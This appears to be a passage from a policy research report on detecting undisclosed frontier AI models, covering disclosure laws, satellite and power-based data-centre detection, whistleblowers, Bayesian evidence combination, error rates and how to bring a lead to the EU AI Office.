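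That reading is plausible, but a recital only helps interpret the articles and creates no duty itself. The same recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, though under it systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. An investigator who finds an internal model above 10^25 FLOP could reasonably argue, but not be certain, that its developer should have notified the Commission.

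The California and New York laws explicitly mention developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every three months. They must also review the assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The summaries don't have to include the test data behind them, and neither law gives the state an independent way to check them.

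New York's disclosure statement doesn't list models, so if a large developer has filed its statement, a secret model in its New York office is not an unregistered model, however capable it is. Proof that the model exists would at most justify asking the state whether the last quarterly summary took it into account.

Constant changes to a system make it hard to say when a duty arose. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company decides for itself what counts as a material change and never identified one. An outsider has no launch date or version number from which to work out whether a deadline was missed.

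Regulators also face a circular problem. To show that a law applies, they need to know the training compute and how the company uses the model, but they can often demand those facts only from a developer they already know the law covers. The bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but officials would still have to know which developers to ask.

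### Should developers report models before release?

According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), only company staff know about the world's most capable AI models. The institute, a conservative US think tank, estimates that these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. It attributes the delay in releasing them to ordinary product work, since engineers need weeks to train a model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks.

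The institute complains that US policy is tied to model releases. The executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before a developer plans to give a model to other trusted partners, so a model with no planned release isn't covered. The order also mentions models "under development", but doesn't make clear whether the government would get access to them. Later that month, the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic named two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and reportedly did not mention successors.

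The institute suggests extending the voluntary framework to undisclosed models, requiring top companies to give agencies access to them, or having companies report on them periodically, perhaps every month. Each option would apply to any model that matches or beats the company's own best on the government's classified tests of cyber ability. This could catch a capable model trained below any compute threshold. But only the company would know it had a model to test, so the system would still depend on the company to disclose it.

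In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) favour more disclosure but take the objections seriously. Disclosing a training run well before release would help competitors, and learning that a rival had moved computing power to internal research might push other companies to do the same. Details of a company's safeguards could help attackers get around them. Running difficult tests on every new version takes computing power and skilled staff. Kwon and Casper add that trade secrets given to a regulator could become public through transparency laws or a security breach, and that a broad definition of internal use could burden ordinary research.

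Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. A developer could immediately tell the regulator how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. It could report test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

The objections apply most strongly to giving several agencies access to an unreleased model, which creates new ways for someone to steal or misuse it. A confidential notice of the model's existence and training compute is much less of a burden, and developers who sell in the EU already have to estimate that compute before a large run. Even a short notice carries a security risk, because a government file of every unreleased model would show a foreign intelligence service which companies to target. Secrecy is dangerous too, according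 to the America First Policy Institute, because a thief could take a model more capable than anything the government has to defend itself with.

### What developers have volunteered

Developers disclose some information about their internal models. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it, and reported a large jump in its cyber abilities. Anthropic also wrote that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that staff who used a preview were on average four times as productive. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. It also announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it.

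Some outsiders have seen more than the public has. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR existing internal documents and answered its questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. David Rein of METR later spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 was about the unreleased research version of Claude that wrote the paper on prime numbers. It doesn't show that this model was more capable overall than the ones on sale, since the model may only have had extra training in mathematics. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, but cites no confirmation from Anthropic.

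None of these disclosures includes the training compute. They also come from companies that wanted credit or trust, so they are weak evidence of how a developer with something to hide would behave.

Investigators might also detect a secret model through its effects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that open sources could show the economic, scientific or military results of a forbidden model. They warn that these results may appear only after the model has done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage, and may be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. An unreleased model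 could have contributed to that increase, but so could the models Anthropic sells.

### What a data centre reveals from outside

Frontier training needs a large building full of chips, and outsiders can learn a lot about such a building.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, building dates, cooling equipment, generators, substation | Who uses the chips, and for what |
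| Thermal images | Whether the site is running, and how it cools its chips | What the chips are computing |
| Building and air-quality permits | Address, owner, planned buildings, generator capacity | Whether the owner followed the plan |
| Grid and utility records | New connections, and the size and steadiness of the load | Whether the load is AI, mining or another industry |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts get from a picture to an amount of computing power. They count the cooling units outside the building and estimate each unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. They then calculate the power of the computing equipment, and from that the number of chips:

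IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The first step can be accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied. Across all sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

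For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. With Epoch's default allowance for cooling and other losses, about 105 MW of that reaches the computing equipment. If the chips are B200s that draw an assumed 1.2 kilowatts each, the building holds about 50,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier for 8-bit training, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 13 days.

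In a year, that one building could therefore train 28 models at New York's threshold, train a single model 28 times as large, or just run existing models for customers. It would look much the same from above in each case. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a site that may experiment on, train or deploy models, and images of the cooling equipment can't show which of these is happening. One company may also own the chips while another runs its models on them under an unpublished contract. The size of a building doesn't limit the size of a model either, because developers can train a model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra.

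A site's electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how much training it did. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting energy use into an approximate number of operations, though they expect such coarse figures to catch only large violations. If an H100 and everything that supports it draw about one kilowatt, a training run of 10^26 operations, which needs 69 million chip-hours, uses about 69 gigawatt-hours. A site of H100s that used 30 gigawatt-hours in a year didn't complete such a run that year, but one that used 300 might have completed anywhere from none to four.

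Utility records can also point to the wrong industry, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories draw a large, steady load day and night, as data centres do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

A power meter at the site could provide more evidence than a monthly bill. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause to exchange results roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' requests doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this pattern and tests it on simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector recognised at least 96% of training runs from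 five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so at that rate a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms daily. A regulator would have to combine results from many periods before acting. The detector hasn't been tested on data from a real large site, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. It needs at least two readings a second from a meter that the operator doesn't control, which an outside researcher won't have. Even a correct result would show only that someone was training a model, not which one.

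### How much of the world's computing is on the map

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public survey of these sites. The survey began in November 2025 with 13 large US sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimated share for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Another Epoch AI page counts 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the 11 gigawatts it gives for New York City's peak demand.

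A secret data centre is much less likely to be on the map than the 46% figure would imply, because Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. It uses satellite images mainly to locate and study those sites. The survey also favours US sites and those that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing, and a run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days on H100s needs only about 32 MW.

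Analysts sometimes find sites they weren't looking for. While searching for a Meta data centre in Ohio, Epoch AI discovered new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. In Mississippi, its analysts knew only the county, and identified Amazon's buildings because they resembled some in Indiana. The owners' recognisable building styles helped in both searches.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. That is probably their best use, because an image shows whether an owner has built what it planned in its permit. The study draws on Epoch AI's project, so it isn't separate evidence that the estimates are accurate.

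Another approach is to count the chips whose owners are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's sales data to show that 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a very loose limit on the largest hidden cluster, because if the missing chips were H100s, there would be about 30 times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

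### What the verification studies expect to find

Since 2024, several groups have studied how governments could detect violations of an international agreement on AI. This is harder than enforcing a registration law, because the violator might be a state with its own intelligence services. These studies are still the most careful work on finding undeclared projects.

| Study | What could work now | View of open sources and satellites | Detection rate |
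|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | On-site inspections; whistleblowers and interviews | Might miss secret data centres, so tracking chips is better | None |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Satellites, whistleblowers, and energy, customs and financial data | Useful for large sites | None |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | A supplement to stronger methods | None |
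| Scher, 2026 | Whistleblowers, ranked first for covert projects | Might work on rule-breakers who aren't hiding | None |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 | Satellites for sites above about 10 MW | Good for tracing chips to owners, less so to buildings | All sites above 10 MW in one test, none of four below |
| Kimpson and colleagues, 2026 | Nothing yet; the detector has worked only in simulation | Not considered; needs a meter on site | At least 96% of openly run training |

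The studies list different methods, but they rate those that need access to a site or its staff as the most promising, and describe public information as a way to decide where to look. Several of the methods in the second column are open only to governments. A researcher can buy satellite images, but can't demand customs records or inspect a building.

Neither of the two detection rates measures the chance of finding an undeclared project. The satellite figure comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish much, since a method that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The operators also weren't trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an operator were trying to, nobody could rule out an undetected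 site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

A site built for the 32 MW run at New York's threshold is above the 10 MW line and should be visible. The same run at the EU's threshold needs only about 3 MW, in the range where the classifier found nothing. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 sites above the line worldwide, and considered that probably an undercount (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten). Even someone with a complete list would still have to find out what each one was used for.

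No study estimates how long detection would take. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that arrive before a rule-breaker has gained a meaningful advantage. Satellite images can meet that standard, because they show cleared land and new roofs long before any chip is running. Evidence about the model itself tends to come later. For example, the invariant subspace proof became public 18 days after Anthropic's internal model found it, and only because Anthropic published it.

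Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how Iraq's secret weapons programme, discovered in 1991, had largely escaped safeguards that concentrated on declared sites.

Scher thinks open sources "might be effective against non-covert rulebreakers", such as people who keep publishing forbidden research because they believe in it. Under a registration law, this group could be large. It would include companies that misread the rule on modified models, underestimated their training compute, or thought the duty didn't cover internal use. These companies have no reason to hide their buildings, staff or papers. Scher and Thiergart also think that watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the opponent is usually a company rather than a state.

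### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal which model ran on the chips, how much compute it took, and what the company told the regulator, all of which public evidence lacks. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, because the programmes need no new technology and other fields already use them. But they consider the programmes' effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

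The number of people who know can be large. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, 85 of them as core contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, each person's chance of reporting, is 0.5% (an invented figure), the chance that at least one person reports is 76% for 287 people and 35% for 85. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. Real colleagues fear the same employer, and each may assume that somebody else will report, so the true chance could be much lower.

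Employees also have to realise that something is wrong. Many engineers on a training run will know roughly how much compute it used, but only a few lawyers and managers will know whether the company notified the regulator. An engineer may reasonably assume that it did. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the authorities. An engineer who had worked on a large model could then notice that it was missing. Baker and colleagues also recommend regular in-person meetings between staff and the regulator, so that an employer can't easily keep anyone from reporting.

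California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the state requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who maintains the chips might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law, which is the one that requires registration.

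Financial rewards can also encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the three shared $83 million. A similar scheme for AI would attract few people if the fine for failing to register were small, because the reward would be a share of that fine.

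Insiders can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so an investigator should check their accounts against public evidence. If an engineer reports that a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a certain building between January and March, satellite images and permits can show whether the building was finished by January and had enough power for the chips. If the building still had no roof in February, the engineer is wrong about the place or the date.

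## Combining the signals and measuring how often they err

An investigator may have a funding record, some job postings, a building permit and a partial fingerprint, none of which is convincing alone. Combining them is risky, because unregistered models are presumably rare and several of the clues may come from the same source.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a watchlist has 60 developers, and 3 of them have an unregistered model. A test based on hiring data flags 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) On average, the test flags 2.4 developers that have an unregistered model and 5.7 that don't, so only about 30% of its roughly eight flags are correct.

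The same result follows from a rule for updating odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × L

L = P(flag if the model exists) / P(flag if it doesn't)

The hiring test has a likelihood ratio, L, of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The odds start at 3 to 57, or 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of 30%. If the analyst adds an equally good electricity test that makes unrelated mistakes, and both tests flag a developer, the odds rise to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%.

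| Rule for flagging a developer | Flags | Real cases among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring test alone | 8.1 | 2.4 | 30% | 80% |
| Both tests, with unrelated mistakes | 2.5 | 1.9 | 77% | 64% |
| Either test, with unrelated mistakes | 13.7 | 2.9 | 21% | 96% |
| Both tests, with partly shared mistakes | 5.0 | 2.2 | 43% | 72% |
| Both tests, where one copies the other | 8.1 | 2.4 | 30% | 80% |

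Requiring both tests to agree makes a flag more trustworthy but misses more real cases. A flag from either test is enough for an analyst who is only choosing whose filings to read next, but the analyst should have flags from both before naming a company to anyone else.

Adding organisations to the list without adding real cases makes each flag less likely to be right. If the three real cases were among 400 organisations instead of 60, the hiring test would produce 42 flags, and only 6% would be right.

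Disease surveillance has the same problem. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pooled results from 34 studies of outbreak-warning systems, some of which use hospital records rather than public sources. The systems caught 64% of real events and correctly dismissed 97% of non-events, but only 36% of their alerts were right. These three figures come from different sets of studies, but they would be consistent if about 2.6% of the possible events examined were real.

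### Clues that share a source

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false (*Phantom Evidence*, 2026). Suppose the electricity evidence comes from a news article whose reporter inferred a large training run from the same job postings. The article will point to the same eight developers, and the precision will stay at 30% however many outlets repeat the story.

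In real cases, the two tests usually share some of their mistakes. In the row for partly shared mistakes, the electricity test flags 90% of the developers that the hiring test rightly flagged and half, rather than a tenth, of those it wrongly flagged. Agreement between the tests then raises the precision to only 43%.

Public clues about AI companies often share an origin. The published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ, but they all come from the company's own filings. Much of the evidence used to wrongly attribute Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek came from one marketplace listing and rumours about a model nobody had seen. An analyst should trace each clue to where it was first published, and count clues that share an origin only once.

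Signals from separate sources aren't necessarily independent either. A company that raises several billion dollars will probably hire training engineers, rent chips and connect a building to the grid. Different people record each of these facts, but all of them follow from the company being a large AI developer. A developer that notified the regulator would leave the same traces, so L is close to 1 for each trace when the question is whether the developer failed to notify. The invented tests above leave out this difficulty.

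Koopmanschap and Barten expect that combining independent methods would improve the chance of finding a hidden data centre, but their analysis suggests it would help less with small ones. A site with about 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and its power draw of about one megawatt isn't unusual. Satellites, aircraft and utility records are therefore all likely to miss the same small sites.

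Disagreement between signals can be as useful as agreement. Xi set up an endpoint that was labelled GLM-5.3 but ran a Kimi model, and rewrote its token counts to match GLM's. The forged counts passed the tokenizer test, but the model answered that it was Kimi, and the contradiction exposed the switch. This check would fail if the operator also told the model to hide its name, as operators of stealth models do.

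Generative AI weakens some evidence by making it easy to fake. Suppose a screenshot in which an anonymous model names its maker would turn up 60% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so that L is 12. If easy faking raises the second figure to 40%, L falls to 1.5 and the screenshot is nearly worthless. (These percentages are invented too.) *Phantom Evidence* places the threat from generative AI in the denominator of L, the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is false.

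### What a clean record of ten cases can prove

Xi's comparison of ten anonymous listings with official specifications found none that pointed to the wrong vendor. That sounds like an error rate of zero, but ten cases are too few to establish one. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is:

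e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten cases with no errors are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. That limit is a little too low, because the formula treats the cases as independent, and Xi's ten come from only six vendors. Three are OpenAI's, and two of those are the same model. If listings from one vendor tend to be right or wrong together, the row for six cases gives a more accurate limit.

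The 26% also applies only to the accuracy of the listings, not to blind identification. Xi classes eight of the ten as "semi-disclosed", meaning the page named the true model, so an analyst could have read the answer there.

The blind evidence is mainly one case, Ox Alpha, whose family and version line Xi identified correctly before the developer came forward. This shows that the method can work, but one attempt is too few to estimate an error rate. A method that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of getting this one right. Xi also mentions a "directional inference" about Owl Alpha that later proved correct, but a prediction that vague is hard to score.

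### Error rates in other fields

Other fields have checked conclusions from public sources against better records. Public health is the closest comparison, because countries must report certain diseases much as developers must notify certain models. In *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting*, Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013) used 29 cases and outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu that the World Health Organization and its animal-health counterpart had reported under mandatory notification. They counted how many of these each of six web-monitoring systems had detected before the official reports. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* makes a similar comparison for two systems, HealthMap and EIOS, in 24 countries.

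Researchers have also used leaked and selected records. *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts, 2013) compared a public tally of Iraqi civilian deaths, based largely on press reports, with a sample of the US military's leaked war logs. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) scored ten kinds of public source on 54 cyberattacks and 12 control cases, most of them serious software flaws with no reported attack.

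| Study | Share of real events found | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Barboza and colleagues | 31% to 38% for each system, 72% for all six together | 3% to 24% for each, 3% together |
| *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* | 9% within two weeks of the start | For EIOS, 0% to 100% depending on the country |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 94% of events with 20 or more deaths, 17% of single killings | Not measured |
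| Emeksiz and colleagues | 6% to 78% for each kind of source | 33% to 100%, in a sample that was 82% attacks |

Together, the six bird-flu systems in Barboza and colleagues' study caught 72% of the events. They would have caught about 93% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so they presumably missed many of the same events. The pooled system also produced 788 alerts for 21 detections, a precision of 3%. That figure is low partly because the researchers counted duplicates and late reports as wrong, but someone still has to read every alert.

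When the researchers later searched by hand for each known event, they found that seven systems together had reported 27 of the 29 before the official notice. The result improved partly because of the extra system and a longer search window, and probably also because the researchers knew what to look for. Xi also knew what to look for in the ten-case comparison.

The Iraq comparison shows that detection can depend strongly on size. In *Iraq War Logs* (2010), an early assessment, Iraq Body Count estimated that the leaked logs contained 15,000 civilian deaths missing from its tally. Most came from incidents that killed one to three people. A search for AI models could easily have the same bias, finding the big laboratories' training runs and missing those of small developers just over the threshold.

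Reports from leading security companies had a precision of 91% in the cyberattack sample, but that figure is inflated because the sample contained far more attacks than controls. Future tests of AI detection should avoid this imbalance. The reports covered 78% of the attacks and 33% of the controls, so L is only about 2.3. If 5% of the events were real attacks, the same share as the 3 developers in 60, the reports would have a precision of 11%. Emeksiz and colleagues warn that their precision figures don't carry over to everyday use.

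Two kinds of source together covered 93% of the attacks, but the sample included only attacks for which some public signal had appeared by the day they happened, so an attack with no public warning could never count as a miss. The rates also vary too much between settings for anyone to apply one of them to AI models.

### Estimating how many models nobody found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching it twice and counting how many animals turn up both times. Investigators could do the same with two lists of unregistered models. Suppose one team finds 12, another team working separately finds 10, and 8 models are on both lists (all invented). The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the models there are, its 10 finds imply a total of 15:

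total = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂ = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and N₁₂ is the number of models on both. Together, the teams found 14 different models, so we estimate that they missed one.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, set out the assumptions behind this formula. Each could fail in a search for AI models:

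| Assumption | How it could fail here | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The population doesn't change between searches | Developers release and withdraw models in the meantime | Too high |
| Every model is equally easy to find | Both teams notice famous developers first | Too low |
| The lists are independent | Both teams read the same marketplace catalogue | Too low |
| Nobody mismatches the entries | One model has two codenames, and the teams fail to connect them | Too high |
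| Every model has some chance of being found | Some models never leave the company or any public trace | Leaves those models out |

Small errors matter when the lists are this short. If the teams failed to recognise two of their eight shared finds as the same models, the formula would give 20 instead of 15. The error can be larger if the teams divide the work. If one searches only marketplaces and the other only data-centre records, they will share few finds, and the estimate could be several times too high.

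No refinement of the formula can correct for models that neither team could ever find. If the example also included 20 internal-only models with no public trace, or 200, the teams would still find 12 and 10 models, with 8 in common. The estimate would still be 15, although the true total would be 35 or 215.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues used the overlap between three lists to estimate deaths in the Gaza Strip from October 2023 to June 2024. They estimated 59,441 deaths, about 26% above the official count and about 10% below previous estimates. Having three lists lets researchers allow for some dependence between them, but they must still assume something about the deaths that no list recorded.

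Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that nobody can test this assumption with the data. Statistical models that fit the lists equally well can imply very different totals. They advise against publishing an estimate unless the context justifies the assumption. An estimate of unregistered AI models could be defensible if it covered only models that outsiders can use, but not if it claimed to include internal ones.

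### Writing conclusions that can be scored

Error rates for detecting unregistered AI models will stay unknown until investigators write down predictions that can turn out wrong. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that did this for political protests in ten Latin American countries, using tweets, news and other public data. The system emailed each forecast to IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, so the email's date showed when the prediction was made. A separate organisation, MITRE, compiled the list of actual protests from newspapers.

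In one month, 69% of the forecasts matched a protest, and the system predicted 82% of the protests. In Brazil it predicted every protest, but only 45% of its forecasts were right, while in Colombia 94% were right but it predicted only 59% of the protests. Protests happen almost daily in Latin America, so some forecasts would be right by luck. To account for this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the system with a simple model that repeated the recent rate of protests, and the system did better. Luck matters for unregistered models too, since a prediction that OpenAI has an unreleased model is likely to be right even if the method behind it is poor.

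An investigator of AI models can follow the same approach before a developer comes forward:

- State the conclusion at the level the evidence supports, such as the model family but not the version, and attach a probability.
- List the rival explanations, with the evidence for and against each.
- Say what finding would show the conclusion to be wrong.
- Fix the date publicly. If the conclusion has to stay private for now, publish a cryptographic hash of the document and release the document later.

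Hashes have two weaknesses. If the document contains only a developer's name, anyone can hash a list of likely names and see which one matches, so the investigator should add a long random string to the document before hashing it. An investigator could also publish hashes of ten documents, each naming a different developer, and later reveal only the correct one. A public log in which the investigator eventually reveals the document behind every hash would address this.

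Analysts who state probabilities can be scored more finely than right or wrong. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. An analyst who gives a claim 77% scores 0.05 if it is true and 0.59 if it is false. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so an analyst whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by doing that.

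Investigators must also be free to answer "cannot attribute", as Xi did for Aurora. But they can use that answer to avoid every hard case, so the record should include both their precision and the share of all models they correctly identified. An investigator who answers 10 of 40 cases and gets 9 right has a precision of 90% but has identified fewer than a quarter of the models.

AI tools that search and summarise public sources need the same scrutiny. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of such tools, found more than 20 papers that list invented facts as a main concern, but only one system whose full output anyone had checked for them. In that system's output, 4% of statements were fabricated or unsupported. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a report with 50 statements would have an 87% chance of containing at least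 one. A person should therefore open the original source for every claim the conclusion depends on.

### A blind test against confidential notifications

A regulator can measure these error rates better than any outsider because it receives confidential notifications from developers. The European Commission could give several teams of analysts the same public data, up to a chosen cutoff date. Each team would estimate the probability that each developer on a watchlist has a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Once every team had submitted its estimates, the Commission would compare them with the notifications it had received by the cutoff date.

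The most important models in such a test are those that developers have notified but not yet announced. There should be some, because the duty to notify can arise before training starts. Models already on sale are easy to find, so including them would inflate the score. Results should also be separate for large and small developers, given how much size mattered in Iraq. Any AI tool the teams use must have no access to later information, or it may identify a model from its announcement.

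Even a good test would leave a wide margin of error. If developers had notified 40 such models and a team found 30, its recall would be 75%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 87%. Precision would be harder to interpret, because flagging a developer that hasn't notified any models could be a mistake or could reveal a real unregistered model. The Commission would have to investigate before counting the flag as an error.

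Publishing the scores could reveal roughly which companies have unannounced models, for example if a team made its ten names public and the Commission announced that nine were right. To avoid this, the Commission could keep the names private and publish only totals for large groups until the developers have announced their models.

It is unclear whether any regulator has run such a test for AI models. Xi's work on Ox Alpha and Epoch AI's check of its own compute estimates are related, but both relied on answers that developers made public. The bird-flu study is a closer precedent because its answers came from mandatory notifications, though the researchers scored existing alerts rather than giving analysts a blind task.

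The test would still overstate how well the analysts can find unregistered models, because every notified model comes from a developer that obeyed the law and had less reason to hide it. The Commission could make the test harder by asking a few willing developers to keep a notified project as secret as they can, without telling the analysts which developers had agreed.

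## Taking a finding to a regulator

An outside investigator can rarely prove that a developer failed to notify a regulator of a model, but the regulator can open an inquiry on much weaker evidence. It can also check whether it received a notification and demand answers from the developer. A good lead gives the regulator a reason to inquire and suggests what to ask. The EU's AI Act is the natural place to start, because it requires developers to give notice of individual models and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

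### Getting a lead to the AI Office

The Act's drafters expected some models to go unreported. According to the Act's explanatory paragraph on these models, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 113* (2024), the Commission should be able to designate a systemic-risk model itself if it learns of one that it did not know about or that the provider failed to report. Designation brings the model under the extra safety duties for systemic-risk models, whether or not the Commission also punishes the provider.

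The recital mentions that the Commission can learn of such a model through the AI Office's own monitoring or through alerts from its scientific panel of independent experts. There is no obvious form for anyone else to use. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about AI systems, not models, and excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for complaints about those three articles, which is open only to companies that build products on somebody else's model.

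The duty to notify is in Article 52, so a missing notification fits neither channel. A downstream company could still complain that its supplier ignores Article 55, which sets the safety duties for systemic-risk models, and mention the missing notification in that complaint. Insiders can use a whistleblower tool, but everyone else has to write to the AI Office directly or approach members of the panel.

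The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names all 60 members and lists compute measurement among their fields. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact at the provider. A well-prepared lead could supply most of this, but the contact requirement is hard to meet for a stealth release, because the developer is unknown. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) also requires a simple majority of the members, which means 31 votes on a full panel.

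### From suspicion to a fine

The Commission needs stronger grounds for some steps than for others:

| Step | What it requires | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The panel has reason to suspect | The AI Office may investigate |
| Information request (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | The provider must answer by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers were insufficient | The AI Office tests the model |
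| Designation (Article 52) | The Commission becomes aware of an un-notified systemic-risk model | Systemic-risk duties apply |
| Interim measures | A prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage | The Commission can keep the model off the market |
| Fine (Article 101) | A finding of intentional or negligent infringement, after hearing the provider | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

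The Act doesn't express these legal tests as percentages, but the gap between the first and the last is wide. In the invented example of 60 developers, a flag from the hiring test was right 30% of the time. That seems enough for a private question, since a developer flagged by mistake would only have to reply. When two independent tests agreed, they were right 77% of the time. No authority should fine a developer on that basis, because nearly one in four of those accused would be innocent.

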